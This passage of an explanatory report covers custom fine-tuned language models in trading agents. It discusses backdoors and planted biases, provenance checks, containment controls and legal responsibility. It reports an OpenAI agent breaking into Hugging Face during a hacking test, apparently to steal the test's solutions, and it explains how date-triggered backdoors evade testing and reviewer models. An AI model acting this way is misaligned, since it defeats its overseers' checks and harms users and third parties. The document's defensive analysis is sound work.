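| Audit with varied prompts | Another model to write the prompts | Many conversations with the custom model | Perhaps, if the prompts compare similar companies or funds |

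The 16-hour estimate is scaled up from Khilar's figure of under 15 minutes for a much smaller model. The user could reuse most of those 16 hours of work for other models with the same base.

The scanner is the most practical way to find a fixed trigger phrase, because researchers have tested it on models of this size and it requires no training. For a constant bias, the user would learn more by comparing the custom model's ratings with the base model's.

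A constant bias is harder to find with these tools than a crude backdoor, but easier to remove. Because it affects ordinary answers, training on unbiased examples of the same kind corrects it directly. Park and colleagues removed one such bias by adjusting a single value.

A user who has enough clean examples to retrain the custom model could use them to fine-tune the original base model instead. This discards everything the unknown publisher changed, although any backdoor already in the base model would remain. In the *AutoBackdoor* experiments, training an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B took only about five and a half minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

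## What does checking a model's origin prove?

Tests and weight inspection can both miss a rare backdoor, so a user may prefer to rely on where the model came from. That can mean checking any of four claims: that the file hasn't changed, that a named party published it, that this party made it from the stated base model and data, and that the model behaves well. The tools for checking origin cover different claims, but none can show that the model behaves well.

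| Check | File unchanged | Named publisher | Stated base and data | Behaves well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned revision or hash | Yes, since someone recorded it | No | No | No |
| Signature | Yes, since signing | Yes, if the user knows whom to expect | No | No |
| Build attestation | Yes, since training | Only if it names one | Yes, if the recording system is trustworthy | No |
| Bill of materials | Only if it includes hashes | States it without proof | States it without proof | No |
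| Lineage test | No | No | The base, but not the data | No |

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a number computed from every bit of a file. The usual function, SHA-256, returns 256 bits, and changing one weight gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so a user who records the hash when testing a model can later confirm that the agent still runs the file that passed.

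Hugging Face keeps every version of a model under an ID computed from its contents. Pinning a revision means requesting one of these IDs instead of the newest version. Anyone who had pinned one of Mir2k's models before 26 November would not have received the malicious template uploaded that day.

An attacker who can replace a file can often replace the hash printed next to it. A signature prevents this by tying the hash to a secret key:

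signature = Sign(private key, hash)

Verify(public key, hash, signature) = valid or invalid

Only the holder of the private key can sign a model, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. A signature in this format covers a list of every file's hash, so changing the chat template breaks the signature just as changing the weights would.

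Publishers can sign models with their own keys or with Sigstore, a free signing service. According to *Sentry* (2025), Sigstore confirms the signer's identity through an existing login account and records the identity and signature in a public log. IBM signs models this way and tells users to check for a specific IBM email address.

Checking for a particular address is essential because anyone can make a valid signature with their own account. The user also has to get that address from somewhere other than the model's page, such as the company's website, since a copycat can put their own address on the model's page.

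### Evidence of how a model was made

A build attestation is a signed record produced by the system that trains the model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions several tools that create one. AIBoMGen records the datasets, training environment and relevant hashes during training. AICert ties the training settings, dataset hashes and resulting model to a proof from the hardware. Without a hardware proof, a publisher who controls the training computer could write a false record.

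Even a correct attestation can describe a poisoned dataset. In the earlier case, with 100 planted examples among 4,000, the attestation would contain the hash of all 4,000. The hash alone doesn't show what the examples contain, but if the publisher also releases the dataset, anyone can confirm that it is the one used and search it for a company that always gets a Buy.

A bill of materials for AI lists a model's ingredients in a form that software can read, including its datasets and licence. Erfan and colleagues generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The program they used also scores completeness in five categories:

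category score = (fields present / fields in category) × weight

The weights add up to 100, and missing important fields lower the score. The average score was 54.3, and no model scored below 46.6, largely because every repository earns points for having a name, a version and a download address. Only 211 of the bills had a meaningful description. The highest-scoring models included many compressed copies of well-known models, so a high score isn't evidence that a model comes from its original developer.

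A lineage test checks the claimed base model without relying on the publisher's word. The simplest version measures how far a weight table W has moved from the same table in the base:

d = ‖W_custom − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖

The double bars mean the overall size of a table. In Khilar's clean fine-tuned models, d was about 0.1%. For two unrelated tables of similar size, d is about √2, or 141%, because their numbers are uncorrelated. Four-bit rounding adds several percent, but a descendant is still far closer to its base than an unrelated model is. The Nvidia user could therefore convert the compressed file's values back to ordinary numbers and use them to test whether the model came from the claimed base.

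Uncompressed weights allow a stricter check. If the card describes a single LoRA adapter 8 numbers wide, the difference between a weight table in the base model and the matching table in the custom model should have a rank of at most 8, apart from rounding errors, so eight pairs of columns and rows are enough to rebuild it. Merging in a second adapter of the same width could raise the rank to 16. But if the publisher trained one adapter on honest and poisoned examples together, the model would still pass this check.

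A match with the base also doesn't show every intermediate step. The publisher may have started from somebody else's backdoored copy of Qwen, which could be nearly as close to the original as a clean copy. A large difference doesn't prove that the model card is false either, because someone can reorder a model's internal units without changing its answers, and a simple comparison would then find no match.

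### From the hub page to Ollama

Suppose the developer of the base model signed it. The file still goes through several steps before the Nvidia user can run it:

| Step | What changes | What can still connect the files |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher downloads the base model | Nothing | The developer's signature |
| The publisher fine-tunes it and merges the adapter | The weights | Chain breaks. A lineage test can support the base, and an attestation can support the data |
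| The publisher converts it to GGUF | The file's layout | Chain breaks. The user can repeat the conversion and compare the results |
| The publisher quantises it to four bits | Nearly every stored weight | Chain breaks. The user can repeat this step too |
| The user downloads it | Nothing | The publisher's hash or signature |
| The user loads it into Ollama | The weights stay the same, but Ollama may use a separate template and settings | The hash of the weights file, and a look at the template in use |

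Quantisation means storing weights at lower precision. It changes the file's exact bits, so the original file's hash and signature can't verify the new one, even if whoever converted it was honest. To repeat the conversion, the user needs the full-precision weights, the same software version and the same settings.

A user who has the full-precision weights, though, can make their own GGUF file instead of using the publisher's. Fine-tuning is then the only step they can't repeat. In the Nvidia example, the publisher offers only the compressed file, so the user has to trust all three of the publisher's changes.

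Sharif has proposed to the Internet Engineering Task Force that publishers sign both the full-precision and the quantised weights, but the proposal has not been adopted as a standard. It cites a 2025 study in which attacks on quantised models succeeded 88.7% of the time and passed standard security checks. Rounding the weights can also change a model's behaviour, so a clean test of the full-precision version doesn't show that the four-bit version is safe.

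In the Ollama library, the part of a model's name after the colon is a tag, such as "8b" in llama3.1:8b. The publisher can move a tag to a different file. TradingAgents requests a model by name and tag, not by hash, so downloading it again can bring in a different model while the agent's settings stay the same. Ollama stores the weights file under its SHA-256 hash, which the user can compare with the hash shown on Hugging Face.

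### How names mislead

An attacker can choose an account name that resembles a trusted one, as the publisher of the fake Privacy Filter did. They may also be able to take over the trusted name itself. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload a different model under the old model's full name.

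If the original owner deletes the account, programs that use the model stop working, which alerts their users. But users may get no warning if the owner first transfers the model to another account. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working after the old account is deleted. Once an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirection ends and the same requests return the attacker's model.

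Two commercial platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. For each platform, Saraf and Balassiano registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access. When they deployed the models, they got into the environments where the models ran. They later removed the code.

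Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names an attacker could claim. Google now scans daily for models with missing authors and blocks their deployment, but the two wrote in September 2025 that the underlying problem remained. They recommend pinning a model to a specific revision or keeping a copy in storage the user controls. A pinned request should fail after a takeover, because the attacker can't create different contents with the same version ID.

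These defences assume that the user chose the right model in the first place. A pinned revision of a lookalike is still the lookalike.

### Relying on one hub

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a test of its hacking ability, apparently to steal the test's solutions. Fortune (2026) called it the first significant autonomous AI hack. The agent got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it then reached the internal network and the systems that manage the company's source code.

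Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models and said that its published software packages were clean. According to the later timeline, the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, and no other public models or datasets were affected. These findings are reassuring, but they depend on the logs and systems that investigators could examine. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no altered package doesn't show that the agent lacked the access to alter one.

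An intruder who could change both a model and its page could also change the hash displayed there, so a user who checked the altered model against that hash would find a match. To detect the change, the user would need a hash recorded earlier or a signature whose key the intruder didn't control.

Users of Hugging Face's older signing feature largely depend on the company to check signatures. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) found in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* that Hugging Face displays whether a signature is valid but doesn't publish the keys that would let others check. When the researchers asked for the keys, the company declined. The feature also signs individual changes to a repository, so one model can contain both signed and unsigned changes. With an OMS signature, users can check the complete list of files on their own computers.

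### How many publishers sign or disclose their data?

Schorlemmer and colleagues found that very few publishers on Hugging Face signed anything. Of 2.02 million changes made to 100,000 repositories in 2023, about 1,240 were signed, and 296 of those signatures were valid, or roughly one valid signature per 6,800 changes. A search of research preprints found no newer count. These figures predate OMS, and HiddenLayer, which helped write that specification, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. Signing may be more common now, but users can still infer almost nothing about a publisher's honesty from a missing signature.

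Signing became common where a hub required it. Maven Central, a library of Java software, has required signatures since 2005. In 2023, 97.1% of its files had them, though only 72.9% of those signatures were valid. Researchers found no increase in signing after well-known cyberattacks. If Hugging Face keeps signing optional, another incident like the July intrusion probably won't lead many more publishers to sign their models.

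More publishers name their training data, though estimates depend on what researchers count:

- An earlier study of 159,000 Hugging Face models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that 14% disclosed their training datasets.
- Erfan and colleagues found a named dataset for 39.35% of their 97,940 models. Among the text-generation models, the share was 37.5%.
- *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts downloads instead of models. Models that disclosed their training data received over 79% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

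Erfan and colleagues left out models with 100 downloads or fewer, so the increase from 14% to 39.35% doesn't show that publishers have become more open. Naming a dataset is also a low standard, because a publisher can name a public finance dataset on the model card and leave out 100 extra examples used in training.

Many model cards describe how the model was trained, but Erfan and colleagues' program found no information about the training process in any of the 97,940 repositories. The program probably fails to recognise those descriptions, and the researchers acknowledge that its extraction method may affect their results.

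### Can a signed model be dishonest?

A dishonest publisher can easily sign a backdoored model. Suppose the publisher in the Nvidia example signs the files, names the real base model and provides a correct attestation for a dataset that nobody else can read. The hash matches, the signature is valid and the lineage test confirms the base, but the model can still favour one company on a chosen date.

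*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) shows the same limit in an experiment with AI agents. One agent extracted a list of requirements, and the system signed the list before other agents used it. When the researchers planted a false line before signing, the share of runs with an unsafe result rose from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b. In all 23 unsafe runs with the false line, the corrupted list had a valid signature. The signature protected the list from later changes, including any corrections.

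Google (2025) calls verifying a model's integrity and provenance "a first step" towards trusting it. Defenders of signing can also argue that a publisher who signs a bad model leaves evidence against themselves. This should deter some publishers if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that someone discovers the manipulation and traces it to the publisher, L is what the publisher then loses, and G is the gain. In the earlier trading example, 4,000 buyers brought the model's maker about $5,800. If the chance of discovery were 1%, the possible loss would have to exceed $580,000. A company like IBM has far more than that to lose. A stranger who signs with a new email account loses almost nothing, and a thief can sign with somebody else's account.

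Accountability therefore makes signatures from established companies more useful, but it adds little to a signature from an unknown publisher like the one in the Nvidia example. Even a company is deterred less if the bias is slight, because p may then be much smaller than 1%.

The argument that signing speeds up recalls is stronger because it doesn't depend on the publisher's motives. Maruseac and colleagues list incident response among the benefits of signing. Once someone finds a backdoor, other hubs and users can search for every affected file using the exact hashes in the signed list. Public signing logs may also help investigators find other models signed by the same account.

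Searching for the original model's hash will also miss converted copies, such as a four-bit version, because their hashes differ. To find them, investigators would need a bill of materials that names the original, or a lineage test on each suspected copy.

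## What limits the damage if the model is bad?

A user can test a model and check its origin but still miss a rare backdoor. The remaining option is to assume the model is hostile and use ordinary code in the agent to limit what the model can do. The Nvidia user wants only a rating, so the model can run without internet access, keys or control over trade size.

### Keeping the model away from the money

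One way to do this is to split the agent into three programs, each in its own sandbox:

1. The model server holds the weights. Once the download is complete, the user cuts off its internet access, so it can only receive prompts and return text.
2. The agent framework fetches prices, filings and news from a short list of permitted addresses. It has no exchange key.
3. The order program holds the exchange key. It accepts a rating in a fixed format, checks it against the hard limits and sends the order. Nothing the model writes can change its code or settings.

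A list of permitted addresses doesn't prevent every leak, because a search query can carry private data. The framework should therefore build its own queries from the ticker symbol and the date. The prompt can also leave out the size of the account, because the order program can convert a rating such as "Overweight" into a fixed percentage of the portfolio. This matters most with an endpoint, because its operator can read every prompt and the user can't put the model in a sandbox.

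| Measure | What it blocks | What it doesn't block |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox without open internet access | Code that reads the user's files and sends them away | Bad ratings |
| No secrets in the prompt | Theft of keys through the model's answers or by an endpoint's operator | Malware that searches the disk |
| Exchange key without withdrawal rights | Direct transfers out of the account | Losing trades |
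| Fixed output format, checked by code | Unknown assets and unexpected tool requests | A valid order for the wrong stock |
| Position and loss limits | One ruinous trade, or losses beyond the limit | Many small losses |
| Human approval above a threshold | Large orders that look wrong to the user | Small orders, and large ones with a convincing explanation |
| Halt without a model call | New orders during a sudden price move | Slow losses, and positions the account already holds |

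### What the exchange key allows

A key that can't withdraw money still lets a thief trade. ForkLog reports that someone used exposed keys from customers of 3Commas, an automated trading platform, to make unauthorised trades in the DMG token. *オープンソースのアキレス腱* (2025), a Japanese checklist from the wallet maker OneKey, recommends separate sub-accounts and keys that work only from listed internet addresses. A sub-account limits the loss to the money in it. The address list makes a stolen key useless on another computer, but it doesn't help if the attacker's code runs on the user's own machine.

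The user also has to check that the key has the intended restrictions. The Hacker News' *Malicious Chrome Extension Steals MEXC API Keys by Masquerading as Trading Tool* (2026) describes a browser add-on that created keys for the exchange MEXC with withdrawals enabled. It altered the page so that withdrawals appeared to be off, then sent the keys to the attacker. The add-on had only 29 downloads, but the trick would work on other exchanges. Checking the key's permissions from a different device would show that withdrawals were enabled.

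### The NOFX leak

In November 2025, a flaw in NOFX's login system, unrelated to the model, exposed users' exchange keys. WquGuru (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of Open Source*, summarises an analysis by the blockchain security company SlowMist. WquGuru had built a similar project and discussed technical matters with NOFX's developers.

From 31 October, NOFX had an administrator mode that was on by default and let every request through without a login. Anyone who found the address of a NOFX server could retrieve the user's exchange settings, which included API keys, their secrets and, for the exchange Aster, a private wallet key.

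On 5 November, the developers added a login check based on signed tokens. But if the user hadn't chosen a signing key, the program used a default one from its public source code, so anyone could forge a token. The server still returned the exchange keys in readable form. On 13 November, the main version of the code still had no login check.

SlowMist scanned the internet and found more than 1,000 publicly accessible NOFX installations. It alerted Binance and OKX, which traced affected customers and helped them replace their keys. According to WquGuru, this work had covered all the exposed keys for centralised exchanges by 17 November. Some users of Aster and Hyperliquid, who trade from their own wallets, were harder to reach. PANews reported the same day that SlowMist's founder, Yu Xian, said a theft had occurred.

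Testing the model could not have prevented this. Exchange keys without withdrawal rights would have blocked direct transfers out of the accounts, and IP allowlists would have stopped the keys from working on other machines. A private wallet key usually can't be restricted in these ways, so the best protection is to keep little money in the wallet.

NOFX's current README describes a much safer design. By default, the program accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, the installer generates any missing encryption keys, and the server encrypts stored exchange credentials. These are the project's own claims, which are weaker evidence than an outside audit. An older installation may remain open to the internet until its owner updates it. The encryption keys are also stored in the same installation as the credentials, so malware that can read the whole folder could still recover the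 credentials.

### Checking each order

The order program should accept only a few fields, such as the ticker symbol, the direction and the size, and reject everything else. Wang and Saxena suggest rules that the model can't override, such as putting no more than 2% of the portfolio into a new position, never trading symbols on a restricted list, and placing no market orders after hours. They also recommend loss limits per asset, per sector and per day. The released academic designs enforce no such limits, so the user has to write them.

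The limits should use data from the broker rather than the model's text. One simulated agent lost 61% because of a false report of its holdings. A rule against selling more shares than the broker's records show would have stopped that agent.

Restricting the agent to heavily traded stocks also removes much of an attacker's motive, since the 1,000 followers in the earlier example could barely move such a stock's price. Rejecting orders priced far from an independently obtained market price stops the agent from buying a thief's asset at an absurd price. Most users should forbid options, because each options order gives the model several more choices to manipulate.

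A person can approve the orders that remain risky, as at level 1 of the autonomy scale from Mao and colleagues. The dollar threshold for approval should apply to the day's total. Otherwise, a model that needs approval for orders above $1,000 could place ten orders of $900 without it. The person also needs evidence from outside the agent, since a bad model can write a persuasive case for its own trade.

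A halt has to work without the model, because a malicious model could keep trading and even a sound one may be too slow to stop. Wang and Saxena measured a median of more than 240 seconds per decision for TradingAgents in its fastest configuration. A simple program can block new orders and cancel open ones at once in response to a price move, a loss or an unusual number of orders. Halting doesn't sell anything, though. According to NOFX, stopping the program does not close its positions, so a person has to decide what to do with them.

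### A simulated crash

The best test of these controls is the simulated market in the FARSIGHT study. Wang and Saxena first measured how three models, gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash, trade a position of 300 shares. Each model saw 108 market situations three times. The situations covered every combination of nine recent price changes, two kinds of position, three stocks, and the presence or absence of the fake investigation report described earlier.

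All three usually sold on that headline, but they reacted differently to prices alone. Luna didn't trade. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its position was already losing money, and did so in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6%. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new.

The researchers then let up to 800 agents with these habits trade one asset for a simulated hour. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds. The asset was always worth $100, and other traders bought when the price fell below that. For every dollar of difference, they bought 80 shares per second, so steady selling pushes the price down by about:

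fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

In one of the three shocks, an outside seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 per second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, close to the simulated 2.6%. Another was a crash the size of the 2010 US crash, with 220,000 shares sold in five minutes. The formula and the simulation both give a fall of about 9.2%. The third was the fake headline, which lowered the price by only 0.1% when no agents were present.

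With 400 agents, the headline caused a fall of about 9.6%. Together they held 120,000 shares, the same number as the outside seller, but sold them within about four minutes. The formula gives a fall of less than 6% for the agents that saw the headline. The rest of the fall probably comes from their large single orders and from a simulation feature that makes each sale move the price more in a volatile market.

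Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. A crash followed the headline in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and all runs with 300 or more. Results were similar with the other models.

The 2010-sized crash did not require false news. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the fall deepened from 9.2% to 17.3% because they sold as prices dropped. With 400 Gemini agents, the fall reached 10.8%, and Luna agents had no effect.

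### What stopped the crash

The researchers tested three controls:

- The automatic halt freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually large fall within 60 seconds.
- The hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position.
- The source check blocks action on a headline until a second source confirms it.

They also simulated the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

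| Controls | Fake headline | Outside seller | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause did not start in any of the 300 headline runs, which used 200 or 400 agents of each model. The pause compares the current price with the average price over the previous five minutes. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

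Hard limits alone still allowed a flash crash in 6% of headline runs with 400 agents, because the agents sold before any of them had lost 3%. The halt worked in all three cases because the first sharp fall triggered it.

The 3% loss limit stops the agent from trading but doesn't sell its shares. When the researchers replaced it with a stop-loss that sells, 400 of 450 shocks made the price fall by more than half. Each wave of sales pushed other agents past their own thresholds. This problem comes from many similar agents trading in one thin market, so it doesn't show that one person with shares in a large company should avoid stop-losses.

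The halt also interrupts normal trading. In an hour without a shock, it stopped trading an average of 0.6 times among 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times among 400 Gemini agents. But it didn't trap investors when bad news was true. In runs where the asset really lost 8% of its value, agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors ended 4 to 6 percentage points behind people who held the shares.

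The size of the crash depends on the assumptions. When agents decided at different intervals, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, but 600 still crashed it in 97%. The results also rely on only nine answers per model for each market situation. Resampling those answers gave values between 15.8% and 18.1% for the 17.3% figure. In a separate check, Luna made live decisions for every agent during the ten minutes after the headline, and the market crashed about as often as in the main test.

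### Would the controls stop a bad model?

None of the three shocks involved a bad model, so the result doesn't directly show what would happen with one. It probably still applies to a backdoor that makes every copy of a model sell on the same day, because the halt and the hard limits depend on prices and positions and work the same way whether a false headline or a backdoor caused the sales.

A bad model can also promote an asset, which makes agents buy it. The simulated halt reacts only to falling prices, so it would also have to react to sudden rises to stop this buying. The position limit blocked all purchases in the test because the agents already held the maximum, but in a real account with room for new positions, it would only limit how much the agent buys. If the asset later becomes worthless, a halt leaves the user holding it, so the loss depends on the position limit.

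The simulation also gave the controls to all agents at once, so it doesn't show how much one careful user gains if everyone else runs the same bad model without the controls.

### The loss that stays within the limits

A patient attacker can keep every trade inside the limits. The monthly loss is roughly:

monthly loss = position cap × loss per trade × number of biased trades

With a 5% cap, 20 biased trades a month and a 2% loss on each position, the portfolio loses 0.05 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.02, or 2%, a month. In a $10,000 portfolio, each trade puts $500 into a stock and loses $10. No single trade looks unusual, since many stocks move 2% on an ordinary day. After a year, the portfolio is about 21% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

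| Position cap | Biased trades a month | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 2% |
| 5% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 20 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 5 | 0.1% |

Tighter limits reduce the loss but also reduce what a good model could earn.

A loss limit may not stop a model that loses money slowly. A rule that halts trading after a 3% loss in one month would never stop a steady loss of 2% a month. A rule that halts trading when the portfolio falls 10% below its highest value would do so in the sixth month if the user's other investments stayed flat, but in a rising market, gains on those investments could hide the losses for much longer.

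Measuring the loss against a suitable index avoids this, though it also produces false alarms. If an honest agent's yearly result typically differs from the index by 10 percentage points in either direction, about one honest agent in six will finish a year at least 10 points behind. A 10-point shortfall is still a reasonable point to stop and investigate, because halting an honest agent for a week usually costs little.

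### Asking a second model

A second model can review each order before it reaches the exchange, but this works only if the reviewer doesn't contain the same backdoor. Two finance-tuned models from different publishers may both come from the same poisoned base, and Boisvert and colleagues found that such a backdoor can survive training on thousands of clean examples. The reviewer should have a different base and come directly from its developer. It also needs the original data, because the custom model's reports may leave out bad news.

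Even unrelated models make similar mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten forecasting models in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Under the earlier correction for correlated answers, that implies a correlation of about 0.68, so two such models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

How much the reviewer helps with false news varies. All three FARSIGHT models sold everything after reading a replay of the fake 2000 press release about the company Emulex, so none of them, as reviewer, would have blocked another's sale. With two other hoaxes, a tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a report of an explosion at the Pentagon, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of decisions. Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions, and its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation. As reviewer, it would have blocked most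 of the other two models' sales.

A reviewer model will miss a planted bias toward a stock that the reviewer would have bought anyway. If a bad model promoted a stock only when the evidence was balanced, then based on Park and colleagues' figures, Qwen3-8B would probably approve about four in five of the biased trades and Mistral-24B about half. The monthly loss of 2% would fall to about 1.6% with Qwen3-8B as the reviewer and about 1% with Mistral-24B.

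The reviewer should be able to reject trades but not propose them, so that it can't place orders if it is also a bad model. It could still do harm by rejecting a sale the user needs, so disagreements about sales should go to a person.

### Paper trading

In paper trading, the agent trades pretend money using live prices and news. Unlike a backtest, this can trigger a backdoor that responds to headlines from after the model's training. It also adds to the evidence from tests the user runs before installing the model. Suppose individual trade returns typically vary by 5 percentage points around their average. After three months and 60 trades, the uncertainty in the average is 5/√60, or about 0.65 points. A bias that lowers returns by 2 points per trade would be noticeable, but a bias of 0.5 points would not.

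A model with a date trigger can behave well until after the trial ends. If the publisher picked a random day in the next two years, a 90-day trial would have about a 12% chance of including it. A publisher who wants many users first would choose a later date, making the chance even lower.

Paper trading also can't show whether someone is profiting from the agent's trades, because simulated orders have no real buyer or seller on the other side. The paper account should look identical to the real one from the model's side, because a backdoor could respond to the word "paper" or to a round starting balance.

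Paper trading is more useful for testing the limits than for showing that the model is safe. The user can replace the model with a short script that always requests the most harmful order the rules allow, such as buying the most volatile permitted stock at the maximum size and selling it after every fall. The simulated losses show roughly how much a hostile model could lose in a day or a month. If the user couldn't afford that loss, the limits are too loose for any custom model.

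## Who is responsible for checking the model?

Every protection described so far works only if the user chooses to set it up. Other people also handle the model or its orders, and some could check things the user can't. But hardly anyone has a duty to check when a private person trades their own money.

### Who can see and change what

| | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model's publisher | The training examples and scoring rule, but not how people use a downloaded file | The model, and any later version |
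| Model hub | Uploaded files, account history and download counts | What it scans, labels or removes, but not copies people already have |
| Endpoint's operator | Every prompt and answer | The model, the template and the answers, at any time |
| Framework's maintainers | Their own code and users' bug reports | Default settings, warnings and the model's permissions |
| Broker | Holdings and orders, but not the weights | Order limits, approval rules and the agent's connection |
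| User | The answers, and the files if the model is local | The choice of model, its permissions and the money at stake |

The model's publisher knows what went into the training, but a dishonest publisher will hide it. The broker can stop an order but can't see the model that proposed it, and the order looks the same whether or not the model is backdoored. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools an outside agent receives, which let it read positions and prices and simulate, place or cancel an order.

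Robinhood's support staff can also review the instructions a customer gave the agent, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. This could reveal that the agent bought a stock the customer had told it to sell. But if the customer asked for promising small companies and the model chose its maker's stock, the trade would still match the instructions.

Financial firms have a similar problem. Yao and colleagues explain that a bank running an open model on its own machines controls the weights but usually relies on someone else's serving software. A bank that uses a cloud service can't see the weights or the serving software.

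### Licences and disclaimers

Xiao and colleagues describe TradingAgents on its project page as a research framework that is "not intended as financial, investment, or trading advice". They also say its performance can vary with the chosen language model, among other factors. The code is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides no warranty and makes users responsible for deciding whether the code suits their purpose. AI Hedge Fund's README has also limited that project to education and research and disclaimed liability for losses.

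These terms leave the user to choose the model, check it and bear the losses. They cover only the framework. A custom model comes with its own licence, which usually offers no warranty either. That disclaimer wouldn't normally protect a publisher who had committed fraud, but the user would have to find the publisher and prove the fraud.

Brokers take a similar position. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents that customers connect. Boston 25 News' *What happens to your money* reports that the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. SIPC, the US insurance scheme for brokerage accounts, replaces assets that go missing when a broker fails, but it doesn't pay for a bad trade at a solvent one.

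Robinhood's customers accept "all risk for trades executed by AI agents". LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) takes this to suggest that the customer is responsible even for the agent's legal violations, but adds that a contract between broker and customer can't determine what regulators may require of either.

### How security guides would classify the model

Three organisations publish widely used guides to attacks on AI systems. OWASP is a non-profit community that ranks software risks, NIST is the US standards agency, and MITRE is a non-profit research organisation that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques. The table shows how their categories would apply to the model in the Nvidia example if it contained a backdoor.

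| Guide | Category |
|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, 2025 | Supply chain (LLM03) and data and model poisoning (LLM04). Excessive agency (LLM06) also applies if the agent can trade without approval |
| OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications, December 2025 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) |
| NIST AI 100-2, March 2025 | A supply-chain attack through model poisoning. Slanted ratings violate the system's integrity, and stolen data violates privacy |
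| MITRE ATLAS, updated continually | "Publish Poisoned Models" for the publisher's step, and "AI Supply Chain Compromise" for the way the model reaches the user |

OWASP's 2025 list for language models was still current when Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues surveyed the field in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026). They summarise the list's poisoning entry as covering corrupted data and backdoors.

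The guides use different labels but give similar advice. OWASP recommends using models from verifiable sources, checking hashes and signatures, and granting only the permissions the task needs. NIST suggests treating a model as an untrusted part of the system. A user who followed OWASP's advice on sources would reject the Nvidia model before testing it, because its publisher has no history and gives no real name. But the guides are voluntary and written mainly for organisations that build or run software.

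### If the publisher planted the bias

US law already prohibits the most profitable schemes. Rule 10b-5 bans deception in connection with buying or selling securities. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the Supreme Court treated an adviser as committing fraud by buying shares, recommending them to clients without disclosing the purchase, and selling after the price rose. A publisher who trades ahead of a model's users does much the same thing through software. Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI* (2026) quotes the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, as saying "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium". If the asset is a cryptocurrency that doesn't count as a security, prosecutors can still use general fraud laws.

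Proving that a publisher biased a model on purpose is hard, because a bias can be accidental. Investigators would want the training examples or evidence that the publisher had traded. They would also need to identify the publisher, and a hub account may not show who that is.

It's less clear whether the publisher counts as an investment adviser, with a duty to act in the user's interest. The Investment Advisers Act covers people who advise on securities as a business and for pay. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't cover genuine newsletters that give every reader the same advice. A free model file resembles a newsletter in that its publisher doesn't know the user, and the publisher also receives no fee. But once the agent gives the model a user's holdings, the model's advice is no longer the same for everyone.

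### Firms have duties that private investors don't

A private person who trades only their own money doesn't have to validate the model or keep records of its advice for a regulator. They must still obey the rules against market manipulation, but breaking those rules generally requires intent or recklessness, so someone whose model traded as part of a scheme without their knowledge would have a good defence. A person who charges friends a fee to run the agent for them may become an adviser, subject to different rules.

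US regulators have mostly told firms that their existing duties cover AI:

- Mondaq's *SEC Commissioner Peirce Addresses Industry* (2026) reports Hester Peirce's view that firms remain responsible for what their AI agents do.
- FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, takes the same position. Its chief information officer, Steve Randich, also wants named people at each firm to be accountable for the models and their results, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.
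- The SEC's examiners plan to check whether firms' algorithms give advice that fits their clients, and to assess risks from outside technology suppliers. National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) dates these plans to 23 October.
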